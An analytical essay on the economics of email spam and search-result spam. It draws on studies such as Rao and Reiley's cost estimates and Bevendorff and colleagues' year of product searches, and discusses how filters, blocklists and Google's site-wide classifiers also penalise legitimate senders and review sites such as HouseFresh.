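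The share of spam that reaches inboxes is almost as uncertain. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's address lists and found that Gmail let 0.007 percent of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo 0.002 percent and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at their own department, on a slightly permissive setting, let in 0.13 percent. These rates are all far below 1.2 percent, but they come from one campaign over a few weeks, and the same experiment found many smaller mail domains that appeared to have no effective filtering. If one in twenty of the messages that mail servers accepted had reached an inbox, the overall share would have been 1.2 percent. A few badly protected systems could therefore account for most of the spam that people saw.

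Rao and Reiley's abstract describes their estimate as the cost to American firms and consumers, while a passage quoted by Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, puts the cost of spam "worldwide" at about $20 billion. Their calculation counts spam worldwide but values the time lost at an American wage. This overstates the American cost, because many of the messages went to people elsewhere. If Americans received a third of the spam that reached inboxes, their lost time would come to $4.6 billion. The calculation probably overstates the worldwide cost too, since an hour was worth less than $25 to most of the world's email users.

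Stop Junk Mail's more basic objection was that people would not have spent those 22 seconds a day earning money. It compared the calculation to putting a price on the time Americans spend blowing their noses. Economists do count lost leisure as a cost, since people value their free time, but a wage is only a rough guide to what a few scattered seconds of it are worth.

The $6.5 billion for defences, which Rao and Reiley took from earlier work by Ferris Research, is also approximate. Gans pointed out that it is about equal to the annual revenue of Symantec, a security company, and that some of what businesses pay is profit for security firms. That profit is a transfer between firms and uses up no resources, so the loss to society is smaller than the spending. He added that security firms, like arms dealers, benefit as long as the contest continues.

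Gans and Hern both put spammers' sales at $300 million, while the abstract gives $200 million. Both figures are before expenses, so spammers' true gain is smaller and the ratio of spam's costs to that gain is higher.

### Worse than stealing cars?

Rao and Reiley compared spam's ratio of social cost to revenue with the ratios for other activities that harm bystanders. In Hern's account, car theft costs society about $10 billion a year and brings the thieves about $1 billion, a ratio of 10. Driving imposes about 5 cents of cost per mile against about 60 cents of revenue, a ratio below 0.1. A May 2012 draft of *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) put spam's ratio at three times that of car theft, which implies about 33 for theft.

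The comparison with driving holds under every change in the table above. The comparison with car theft is less secure, because halving every input gives spam a ratio of 21, between the two figures for theft. The ratio measures how wasteful an activity is, not how much total harm it does. Driving's small cost per mile can add up to far more than the cost of spam.

One commenter on MetaFilter thought the comparison with legal advertising was unfair, because Rao and Reiley did not count the time people spend watching commercials the way they counted time spent on spam. Television and YouTube advertisements take up far more than five seconds, but they pay for the programmes, while spam gives its recipient nothing in return.

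### Losses outside the sum

The reconstructed $20 billion sum covers deleting messages and paying for defences, but not the costs to people whose computers are infected through spam. The Storm researchers measured these infections as well. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that asked recipients to download a program, which would have added their computer to the botnet. The researchers replaced it with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it. Of 83.7 million postcard messages, 316 led to a machine running the program, or about one in 265,000. Recipients were about 47 times as likely to run an unknown program as to try to buy pills. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 machines to Storm every day.

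The sum also leaves out money lost to fraud, including phishing, in which a message impersonates a bank or a colleague to obtain passwords or payments. Phishing needs few victims to be profitable. A spammer who pays $30 per million messages and earns $50 a sale needs one buyer per 1.7 million messages to break even. If a fraudster paid the same and took $3,000 from each victim, one victim per 100 million messages would be enough. A filter that makes selling pills by spam unprofitable can therefore leave phishing profitable, and counting only the time people spend deleting spam would miss most of the damage.

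Spam filters also do harm when they catch legitimate mail. Interviewed for *The surprising economics of spam* (Wood, 2012), Rao named legitimate messages that end up in the wrong folder as one of the two ways spam wastes people's time. A small merchant on MetaFilter wrote that incoming spam was no longer a problem, but customers' filters trapped his replies to their orders, and he would gladly pay postage to get through.

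AI-written spam would change these figures mainly by being more persuasive, because spammers could already vary their messages easily. By 2008 Storm's machines used templates to make every message different, to get past filters that look for repeated text. Suppose that better writing doubled the share of inbox readers who click in Rao and Reiley's typical campaign. The spammer would then need about 4 million messages per sale instead of 8.3 million, and filters would have to let through half as many messages to restore the spammer's original return.

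### What the filters held back

If only 1.2 percent of spam reached inboxes, filters and blocklists stopped nearly 99 of every 100 spam messages. Rao and Reiley estimated that without them, people would have received about 100 times as much spam and lost over $1 trillion a year. They warned against taking that figure literally, since email would hardly have been popular with so much spam. People would have stopped using it long before they lost that much time. The real benefit of filtering is therefore the value of having usable email, which nobody in this debate has measured.

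Filtering also led spammers to send more spam. Because an extra message costs almost nothing to send, a spammer who finds that half as many get through can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues describe how each improvement in filtering led spammers to vary their messages more and send more of them. Recipients may then see as much spam as before, while mail providers need more servers. According to Rao and Reiley, spam forced providers to maintain more than five times the server capacity they would have needed without it. About a third of their $20 billion estimate is the cost of the defences, so even a perfect filter would not eliminate the cost of spam.

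Attacks on spammers' machines reduced the amount of spam sent. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes Rao and Reiley's account of Rustock, a botnet of more than a million computers that could send 30 billion messages a day. Microsoft, Pfizer and others traced the servers that controlled it and seized them in March 2011 under court orders from the United States and the Netherlands. Spam worldwide fell by a third at about the same time.

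Cheaper legal advertising may also have helped reduce spam. Spam made up 72.1 percent of email in 2012, its lowest share in five years, according to a report from the security company Kaspersky covered in Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013). Kaspersky estimated that bringing one visitor to a site cost about $4.45 through spam and about 10 cents through a Facebook advertisement. Filters probably explain part of that gap, because they are why spammers must send so many messages for each click. The Storm figures also suggest that spam was expensive per visitor, since each visitor to the pharmacy would have cost about $2.60 at the retail price of sending.

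Gans called the $8 billion to $20 billion a year the price of letting anyone email a stranger. He wondered whether that was worth paying, and suggested that people might prefer a closed circle of correspondents, which Facebook seemed to be moving towards at the time.

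## What happened to search results

Search spam tends to reach people closer to a purchase than email spam does. Someone who searches for "best headphones" is probably about to buy a pair. If enough of these searchers see a page, it can make money without helping any of them.

### How a spam page makes money

Most spam reviews live on affiliate commissions, advertising or both. Suppose a list of recommended headphones gets 1,000 visits a month. One visitor in ten clicks through to a shop, one in twenty of those buys a $100 pair, and the shop pays a 3 percent commission. The page earns

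1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × $3 = $15 a month

If display advertisements bring in another $10 per thousand visits, the total is $25. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the financial problem facing an honest reviewer. Buying ten pairs to test would cost $1,000, which the page would take 40 months to earn back. A list copied from the manufacturers' descriptions looks much the same in search results and could pay for itself within a month.

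Each visit in this example is worth 2.5 cents. According to *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written commercial blog posts, language models have driven the cost of producing one more page toward zero. A page that costs a cent to generate makes a profit on its first visitor, so it makes sense to write for rare searches, such as "best anvils", where few serious reviewers compete. Search marketers call these searches the long tail.

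Most of the commissions come from Amazon, whose affiliate programme was ten times as common as any other in the results that Bevendorff and colleagues collected. Amazon pays when a visitor buys, whether or not the recommendation was good.

### Making, buying and renting a reputation

A new page on an unknown site rarely ranks for a profitable search, so spammers need a reputation, which they can build by creating links to their pages. The link farms of the early 2000s linked densely to each other, which helped search engines spot them. A private blog network hides the connection better. One owner runs many sites that look independent, fills them with passable articles and links each one to the page that earns the money. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of content planted for AI search engines to cite, lists earlier research on such networks and on SEO botnets, groups of hacked websites under one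 controller.

Spammers can rise in search results more quickly by buying an expired web address. When a charity or magazine lets its address lapse, other sites' links still point there, so the buyer inherits them and some of the old site's standing. Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) warns that visitors may also mistake the new content for part of the old site. Using an internet archive, Bevendorff and colleagues found that some spam sites in their results, including socialmoms.com, had quite likely been sold or hijacked. Other sites began as what looked like ordinary review pages and later switched to mass-produced lists of products scraped from Amazon.

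Spammers can also pay to use the reputation of a site that is still running. Google's example is a trusted educational website that publishes someone else's reviews of payday loans. Some magazines use their own reputations in a similar way. Magazines were the most common kind of newcomer among the top sites in the Bevendorff study, which suggested to the researchers that running a low-quality review section on the side is lucrative.

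All these methods are more profitable at scale, because a spammer who publishes enough pages can lose most of them and still make money. GSQi, a search consultancy, described a site with 1.5 million pages in Google's index that fell in the rankings after a spam update in August 2026. Software had produced about 85 percent of its pages. Every section of the site dropped, including content that appeared to be genuine contributions from users.

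### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues tried to find out whether search engines or spammers were winning. Spam in the results would rise over the year if search engines were losing, fall if they were winning, and rise and fall repeatedly if the lead kept changing.

The researchers took two public lists of product categories and put "best" in front of each entry. They dropped categories that people don't review in the usual way, such as live animals and aeroplanes, which left 7,392 queries. They first collected the top 20 results for every query on 24 August 2022, then repeated this about every two weeks from 26 October until 19 September 2023, leaving out paid advertisements. Each round produced about 148,000 results.

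The researchers used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study in effect compares two commercial engines. For a baseline, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that optimizers have no reason to target. It ranks pages by matching words, much as early search engines did, and searches ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

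To find affiliate pages, the researchers checked every link against the patterns used by the nine largest affiliate networks. They identified reviews with a simple program that looked for phrases such as "top picks" in a page's headings and was right 79 percent of the time. Two of the researchers also sorted the sites that appeared most often by hand into categories, including spam and "review farms", which mass-produce low-effort product lists.

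| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir baseline | Web sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% | 2.35% |
| Pages that looked like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| Spam sites and review farms among the most frequent sites | 11 of 45 | 23 of 62 | 28 of 62 | 4 of 30 | not applicable |

Affiliate pages were about twelve times as common in Google's results as in the web sample, but much of that gap comes from the queries. A search for the best headphones will return reviews, which often carry affiliate links. Even the baseline returned affiliate pages 18 percent of the time.

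Google also returned more reviews than the baseline did. Dividing the first row by the second roughly measures how commercial each engine's reviews were, although some affiliate pages are not reviews. The result is 0.46 for the baseline, 0.54 for Google and 0.71 for Bing. By this measure, Google's reviews were only a little more commercial than those of the baseline, which nobody games, and Bing's were much more so.

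The third row is harder to trust because the two raters agreed on about three quarters of their labels. They most often disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and whether a review farm was spam. They settled these cases in the site's favour.

### Do worse pages rank higher?

On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer text and simpler language. They also had more headings relative to their length, and the headings were more generic. The researchers inspected some of these pages and suggested that as reviews add affiliate links, they become more like lists, with a little filler text for each product.

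The correlation between a result's position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. This overstates the relationship for individual pages, because it compares 20 averages, one for each position, and each covers so many pages that the differences between them cancel out. When the researchers tried to predict a page's position from its features, the effect was small, so the number of affiliate links on a page is a poor guide to where it will rank.

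The correlation doesn't show that Google rewards affiliate links. Sites that earn commissions have more money to spend on optimization, and a long list of products may be a good match for a search that begins with "best".

The evidence on text quality is indirect. The researchers measured how varied the vocabulary was and how much of the text consisted of function words, such as "the" and "of". Less variety and more function words suggested repetitive writing, and higher-ranked pages had both. But the share of different words falls as any text gets longer, and higher-ranked pages were longer. The vocabulary pattern also did not hold in the top five positions. The function-word result is stronger, but nobody checked whether the repetitive pages gave worse advice.

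### Spam falls, then creeps back

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. To follow the pages with the most affiliate links, the researchers tracked the number of these links that only one page in twenty exceeded. In Google's results, this number dropped sharply after September 2022, then fell by a smaller amount after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly returned to the results.

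Most outright spam sites stayed in the results only briefly. More persistent ones, such as findthisbest.com, lasted through several rounds of data collection, then often disappeared, at least for a while, within two weeks of an update. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were most likely taking turns gaining the advantage.

Bing started out worse but improved even more. Between February and August 2023, its figure for the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent. Bing announces fewer details about its changes, so the researchers could not tell whether it had cracked down on spam or had benefited from Google's updates. A spam site that closes because it has lost its Google traffic disappears from Bing too, so Google's defences may also protect people who never use Google.

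The evidence for the sharpest drop is thin. The researchers collected results only once before the August and September 2022 updates, and not again until late October. They also could not observe what would have happened without the updates.

### What the headlines added

"Is Google Getting Worse?" covers only one genre, in English, for about a year, so it can't answer that question for search as a whole. It has no figures from before August 2022, so it can't compare recent results with those of a decade earlier. Over the year studied, Google's results improved somewhat on affiliate spam, and in the last two rounds of collection the association between high rank and affiliate links became much weaker. But the vocabulary in results became steadily less varied on all three engines, which might reflect worse writing, more AI text or longer pages.

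404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* said that low-quality spam had "taken over" Google search. TechRadar's *Google search might be getting worse* called the study's answer "essentially a resounding 'yes'", but added that the study covered only product reviews. Barry Schwartz, who runs the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, asked whether he had misread the paper, since it said that Google had improved. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* reported that Google had improved, but only briefly.

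The paper's wording contributed to some of this. The researchers write in the introduction that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game", and in the abstract that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but they counted it on 29 percent of pages for Google and 42 percent for Bing. Elsewhere they make a narrower claim, that the majority of high-ranking product reviews use affiliate marketing, which is more consistent with those figures.

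### Google's own numbers

Google reported much larger gains. In March 2024 it predicted that its latest changes, together with earlier work, would cut low-quality and unoriginal content in search results by 40 percent. In April it raised the figure to 45 percent. The earlier work began in 2022, so the 45 percent covers about two years of changes, including the year Bevendorff and colleagues studied.

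The announcement didn't include the share of results that were low-quality before or after the change. A 45 percent cut would leave 5.5 percent if the share had been 10 percent, but 22 percent if it had been 40 percent, enough that searchers would still often see low-quality pages. Google also measured the reduction itself, using its own definition of low quality.

Google describes its spam updates as improvements to automated systems such as SpamBrain, which uses AI to detect spam. The September 2026 update, the fourth that year, took two weeks to roll out, while the previous few had taken two days (Schwartz, 2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*). Four updates in seven months could mean that Google is working hard or that spam keeps returning, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

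Some people in the search industry had suspected that Google was neglecting its fight against spam. One marketer wrote that he had thought the company was putting its staff on Gemini, its AI model, while mass-produced lists climbed the rankings, but that the August update changed his mind. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Confirms Search Spam Team Is Fighting & Well Resourced* (2026) reports that Rajan Patel, a vice president of engineering for Google Search, then confirmed that the spam team was well resourced.

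### More AI text on the web

The Bevendorff study ended in September 2023, when AI writing tools were still new to most publishers. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, have since measured how far AI text has spread. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Detectors make mistakes, so the researchers used pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing.

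By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The marketing firm Graphite found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be right, because the overall share keeps rising as long as AI text is more common in new pages than in existing ones.

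These figures describe the web, but search results show only a selection of it. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank score and found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages on the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected. A search engine that favours well-linked sites should therefore show less AI text than a random sample of the web would. This effect is probably weakest for rare searches, which the best-connected sites are less likely to cover.

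A page with AI text isn't necessarily spam. The least connected sites include a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon, whose owners may have used AI to tidy up a description of their business. Google's policy allows such uses but penalises mass-produced pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them.

Outside researchers are also finding it harder to see what Google shows its users, possibly because Google is trying to stop optimizers from studying its rankings. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has been sending altered results to suspected rank trackers, programs that query it automatically to record rankings. One tracker found that 8 percent of the pages it had collected since 13 September 2026 were altered, with social media sites and forums replacing the sites it was following. Ahrefs, which sells search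 data, put the share at 5 to 20 percent, depending on the provider. Anyone who repeated the Bevendorff study with automated queries might conclude that Google had suddenly begun to favour forums.

### A company with little to fear

Some critics think search results are poor mainly because Google has no serious competitor and can let their quality slip, and that the contest with spammers matters much less. In *Google Quality Issues*, the Open Markets Institute writes that a monopolist "has no real incentives to improve the quality of its search results". The institute campaigns against monopolies and filed briefs supporting the government in the cases against Google.

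The main evidence comes from the courts. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. A 2020 Google study had indicated that the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power. In a competitive market, a firm that lowers its quality loses customers, just as it does when it raises its prices.

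That finding concerns what Google could get away with. Mehta did not find that Google had let spam into its results to make money. He also called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine", which Google was keen to repeat. Sanderson (2024), in *A US judge just called Google the 'highest quality search engine'*, points out that Mehta attributed that quality partly to the illegal monopoly.

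Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years and set up the experiments, disputed the court's reading of them in May 2025. In posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected, he wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when search results get worse, and that the judge had mistaken large effects for small ones. He found it perverse to use a company's quality experiments as evidence that it had no reason to care about quality. He also said that Google keeps its search and advertising teams so separate that he never learned how the experiments affected advertising revenue.

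That last point weakens his objection. Moulton could see how much people used the search engine, but the court's finding was about money, and usage and revenue don't always rise and fall together. A person who gets poor results may search again and see a second set of ads before giving up. Moulton himself recommended a paper on how short-term and long-term measures of usage can conflict. He also said his team tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative.

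Google responded in court that its search quality has greatly improved. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*, Google sets yearly goals for its information satisfaction ("IS") score. Human raters produce the score by judging the results for a random sample of real searches. *Appendix I* to a 2020 UK government study of online platforms reports that Google's results beat Bing's in all 98 American tests of this kind between 2017 and 2020, by 8.1 percentage points in the latest.

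The IS score is itself a proxy, since a rater can see that a page is about headphones but may not know whether its writer ever used a pair. Product searches are also only a fraction of a random sample of searches. The score could therefore rise for years while shoppers had good reason to complain.

Moulton offered another explanation for the complaints. He wrote that people expect more from search than they used to and that the market for writing web pages has largely disappeared. If he is right, some results are poor because nobody can earn a living by writing better pages, and a better ranking system wouldn't change that.

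### Telling the causes apart

The two explanations overlap. Spammers create the problem, but the search engine decides how much to spend on fighting it, and a company that won't lose customers has less reason to spend. Google also loses little when a searcher wastes ten minutes on a bad list. It may even gain a little, because it sells display advertising on other companies' websites. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) recounts that a second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in the tools for selling those ads.

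The comparison with Bing suggests that market power isn't the whole explanation. Bing has far fewer users than Google and a strong incentive to win more, yet its results contained more affiliate pages and more spam. But Mehta also found that Google's default deals had kept rivals from getting enough searches to improve, so Bing may have had reason to fight spam but too few searches to do it well.

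Comparing different kinds of search would better show whether gaming made Google's results worse, because spammers concentrate on searches that lead to money. If results got worse for shopping but stayed good for questions such as the height of a mountain, gaming would be the likelier cause. If they got worse for both, there would have to be another cause, such as the company's own choices or a shortage of good pages. This test would need independent raters and results from several years. The Bevendorff study covered only shopping searches in a single year.

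Google's internal records could reveal more. The most telling documents would show that managers rejected a change because of its effect on revenue, even though engineers knew it would reduce spam. Comparing the spam team's budget with the volume of spam over time would show whether the company cut its effort when it felt secure.

If market power is the main cause of poor search results, a credible rival should push Google to improve them. Google's largest drop in affiliate spam in the Bevendorff study came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so fear of chatbots can't have caused it. The courts could provide a cleaner test by weakening Google's position, but so far they have left most of it intact. Neither judge ordered a break-up, and Mehta let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The government has asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, according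 to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Researchers already have a smaller experiment in Europe. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from 30 August 2026 its manual penalties for renting out a site's reputation would no longer affect search results in the European Economic Area. Google made the change after talks with the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on dominant platforms. It may still rank the rented section separately from the rest of the site. The same page can now be penalised in results shown in New York but not in Paris. Researchers could measure how much the penalties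 achieve by comparing how far rented reviews spread in the two cities. If the results stay alike, the penalties were probably doing less than Google believed.

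## Legitimate senders and websites shut out by the defences

A false positive is a legitimate message, site or person that a defence treats as abusive. Some are mistakes about a single item, as when a filter takes a real invoice for a fake one. Many of the more damaging ones happen because the defence judged a whole group at once. Judging an entire mail server or website takes less work than judging thousands of messages or pages separately, and it is harder to evade, but it also penalises group members who did nothing wrong. Secret rules make these judgements hard to contest, and if the decision was automatic, there may be nobody to appeal to.

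### One spammer on a shared server

Blocklists work on internet addresses, which small firms usually share. A hosting company may put several hundred customers on one machine, so all their mail leaves from the same address.

Suppose 300 firms share a server and each sends 20 messages a day, 6,000 in total. A criminal breaks into one firm's website through an out-of-date plug-in and uses it to send 50,000 spam messages in a day. Some reach spam traps, which are unused email addresses that blocklist operators monitor because no legitimate sender should be writing to them. An operator lists the server's IP address, and mail systems that use the list start rejecting everything the server sends. The listing is reasonable, since 89 percent of the server's mail that day was spam, but it stops the other 299 firms from reaching many of their customers. If the hosting company takes two days to find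 the hacked site and get the IP address off the list, about 12,000 legitimate messages are at risk.

A firm whose message bounces knows that something is wrong. If a filter puts the message in the junk folder instead, the firm may conclude that the customer has lost interest.

Blocklist operators sometimes also list neighbouring addresses that belong to the same hosting company, deliberately harming its other customers so that they will press it to throw the spammer out. A hosting company has little reason to care about spam sent to strangers, but it doesn't want to lose paying customers.

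Running a mail server at home is harder still. Many home internet providers block the channel that mail servers use to reach each other, because hijacked home computers sent so much spam through it. Spamhaus, which runs some of the most widely used blocklists, also publishes a list of home address ranges that shouldn't be sending mail directly, whether or not anyone there has sent spam. Renting a server gets around both obstacles, but the rented address may carry its previous user's bad reputation. Even with a clean address, a household or small shop sends too little mail to build a history, and botnets led filter designers to distrust senders without one. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer who had run his own mail server since 1999, gave it up in 2022 because the large providers would not reliably deliver his messages.

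### Why people moved to the big providers

Most people in Fenollosa's position end up with an account at one of the companies whose filters were rejecting them. Rao and Reiley reported that the three largest webmail providers' combined share rose from 55 percent in 2006 to nearly 85 percent in 2012, which they attributed partly to economies of scale in filtering. When a few Gmail users mark a message as spam, Google can use their reports to protect millions of other inboxes, whereas a firm with 50 mailboxes may receive only one copy. In the Storm experiment, the filter at the researchers' own department let through about 19 times the share of pharmacy spam that Gmail did.

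Those rates cover only the spam that got through. A filter can lower them by throwing out more genuine mail, and the experiment didn't test for this. Filtering also can't explain the whole shift, since Gmail attracted users with generous free storage and smartphones later came ready to use it.

As more people get their email from the same few providers, each filter's mistakes do more harm. In 2006, a small firm that all three providers blocked would have lost touch with about 55 percent of the people these figures cover. In 2012, it would have lost touch with nearly 85 percent. Such a firm has a strong reason to move its own mail to one of the three, which increases their share further. A provider's filter can bring in customers this way even if the provider didn't plan it.

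### Rules for bulk senders

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk mail, which took effect in February 2024. Google applies the full set to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must prove who they are with three systems. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, such as example.com. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature showing that the message belongs to the domain and wasn't altered on the way. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner publish what they want done with mail that fails.

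Marketing messages must also let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and senders must keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, in May 2025. Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules in November 2025.

Senders can read these rules and test their own messages against them, which they can't do with a secret filter. Complying is a small, mostly one-time job for a firm with technical staff. It may be harder for a charity, because its newsletter, donation receipts and event invitations often come from three different services, each needing its own entry in the domain's records. This work is an example of the social burden in Milli and colleagues' model. It can also arrive suddenly, because Google permanently counts a domain as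 a bulk sender once it has passed 5,000 messages in a day. One large appeal before Christmas can therefore bring the rest of the charity's mail under the bulk-sender rules.

The complaint limit is tight for small mailings. It allows fewer than three reports per thousand messages, so two reports from a mailing to 600 Gmail users are enough to exceed it. Some readers click "report spam" on newsletters they signed up for because it is quicker than finding the unsubscribe link.

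Authentication also fails for some people who have done everything correctly. A forwarded message can fail SPF because it arrives from a server that is not on the original sender's SPF list. A discussion list that adds a footer to each post changes the text and so breaks the DKIM signature. If the owner of the sender's domain has asked receivers to reject mail that fails authentication, list members may never see the post. To avoid this, many lists now replace the author's address with their own, which makes it harder to see who wrote what and to reply privately.

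There is little good evidence on who failed these rules, and the number of honest senders who lost mail is unknown. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This shows that the rules had a large effect, but the figure counts messages rather than senders, and it combines forged bank alerts with newsletters from clubs that had not set up their records. Unauthenticated mail falls when a club gives up on email, but also when a spammer learns to authenticate. Authentication only identifies the domain that sent a message, so a spammer can pass by registering a new domain and publishing the correct records, which can be done in an afternoon.

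### A score for the whole website

Google made a similar group judgment about websites. In August 2022 it launched the helpful content system, an automated classifier meant to identify sites with content written mainly to attract search traffic. The classifier scored each site as a whole, so if a site had a relatively high amount of unhelpful content, all its pages were less likely to rank well, including the useful ones.

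Google had a good reason to score whole sites. A copied list of headphones can look much like a tested one, so a single page may not contain enough evidence, but a thousand such pages on one site are easier to recognise. Suppose, though, that a site has 100 carefully researched reviews and 300 thin pages. The site-wide score lowers the ranking of all 400, whereas a system that judged each page could leave the 100 reviews alone. The owner could delete the thin pages, but Google warned that recovery might take months because the classifier had to detect that the improvement had lasted.

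Google published questions for site owners to ask themselves, such as whether readers would leave feeling they had learned enough, but not the features its helpful content classifier measured. In March 2024 it merged the classifier into its core ranking, where several systems now assess helpfulness together. A site owner whose traffic falls can no longer identify one helpful content update as the likely cause.

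### HouseFresh loses its readers

Gisele Navarro and her husband had been building HouseFresh since 2020, reviewing air purifiers that included ones they thought were bad. In February 2024, shortly after the site published a complaint about big publishers, a Nieman Lab writer found it in 60th place in Google's results, far below magazines such as Better Homes & Gardens and Good Housekeeping.

According to PPC Land, the site had already lost 95 percent of its Google traffic after the helpful content update of September 2023, going from 4,000 visitors a day to about 200. Search Engine Land's *Small review site lost 91% of its Google traffic* links the loss to the core update of March 2024 instead. Because the two accounts date the loss differently, its cause is unclear. Google also changed several systems at once in March 2024, including the helpful content system.

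HouseFresh got far more public attention than most sites in its position. In the ten weeks after the February article, its staff say they heard from air purifier manufacturers, technology journalists, and employees of Google and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith (HouseFresh, 2024). Its traffic still did not recover that year. If it stayed near 200 visitors a day from March 2024 until the autumn of 2025, the site lost roughly two million visits.

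In October 2025 Navarro announced a recovery and shared a graph showing the site above its peak from before September 2023, PPC Land reported. But Google now answers many questions at the top of its results page, so a site can regain its old rankings and still get fewer clicks. Despite the recovery, Navarro advised in AdExchanger's *HouseFresh Clears The Air On Google's Changing Search Experience* against relying on whatever stability Google traffic once gave the site.

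Navarro attributed HouseFresh's recovery to "hard work and a lot of luck". The site had improved its design and articles, but she did not think any particular change had made the difference. By then, only she and the founder, Danny Ashton, were working on it. HouseFresh had also built a popular YouTube channel and worked with Linus Tech Tips, a technology channel with a very large audience, and many more people began searching for HouseFresh by name as a result. Meanwhile, Google had updated its rankings several times and begun penalising publishers that rented out parts of their sites. Others on social media credited Nick Fox, who replaced Prabhakar Raghavan in October 2024 as head of the division that includes search. Navarro replied that this explanation fitted the timeline, but so did most of the others.

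Still, Google's systems ranked much the same site near the bottom in 2024 and above its old peak in 2025. Unless the site or its competitors had changed a great deal, at least one of those rankings was wrong.

### Sites that did not recover

Recoveries like this one are rare. According to PPC Land, there were no documented recoveries among sites hit by the helpful content updates until the August 2024 core update, and some of the sites that recovered lost ground again that December. Test Coches, a Spanish car site founded by Carlos González in 2014, lost three million monthly readers after the September 2023 update and was left with thousands, although people wrote all its content. GGRecon, a British video game site, revised its content to follow Google's guidelines, saw no improvement and closed.

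Trying to recover can also be expensive. An Australian lifestyle publication fell from eight million monthly visitors to 300,000 and spent $200,000 trying to reverse the loss, without meaningful results. Secrecy about ranking criteria adds to the cost, because a publisher that doesn't know which feature caused the fall may pay to change a dozen unrelated ones.

The people who work for these sites also suffer. The New Straits Times (2024) reported in July that online businesses were considering layoffs and closures after the changes of March and April. A writer of good articles can lose a job because of pages someone else wrote for the same site.

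Tom Capper of Moz, a company that sells search marketing software, compared sites that lost out in the helpful content updates with sites that did not. PPC Land reports that the losers had an average Brand Authority of 37, against 50 to 52 for the rest. Brand Authority is Moz's estimate of how well known a brand is, and Domain Authority is its score for the strength of a site's links. The losers' Domain Authority was about twice their Brand Authority, while for other sites it was about 1.4 times as high. Multiplying these figures gives both groups a Domain Authority of a little over 70. The losers therefore seem to have been about as well linked as the other sites, but less well known.

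That result is ambiguous because a site with many links and little public recognition may have bought or engineered its links, which Google would want to catch, or may be a good small site that specialists link to and the general public has never heard of. If the classifier can't separate the two, it will demote both. HouseFresh's experience fits the second explanation, since its recovery followed a large rise in the number of people searching for it by name, but a single site can't settle the question.

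### How often is the defence wrong?

Most of these accounts come from the sites themselves. Owners can report their own traffic accurately, and outside tools can confirm that a site's rankings fell, but owners are poor judges of whether their pages deserved to rank. Sites that lose traffic also speak up more than sites that gain it. Other car sites may have gained the readers that Test Coches lost, but they had no reason to complain. The accounts also miss some losses, because owners who close quietly don't report them.

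A classifier with a low error rate can still wrongly demote many sites. Suppose it examines 1,000 sites, of which 100 are unhelpful. It catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 good ones, or 45 sites. Google could truthfully call the classifier 95 percent accurate on good sites, even though more than a third of the 125 sites it demoted did not deserve it. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are not public.

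Outsiders can't use complaints from sites to work out what share of good sites lose traffic in a Google update. *On-Page Features That Correlate With Big Google Updates*, from the search marketing newsletter Zyppy, compared 50 sites with large gains or losses on more than 50 features, such as advertising and affiliate links. The comparison can show how winners and losers differ, but not what share of good sites lost, because it included only sites whose traffic had changed sharply. Estimating that share would need a random sample of sites from before an update, and reviewers who rated them without knowing which had fallen.

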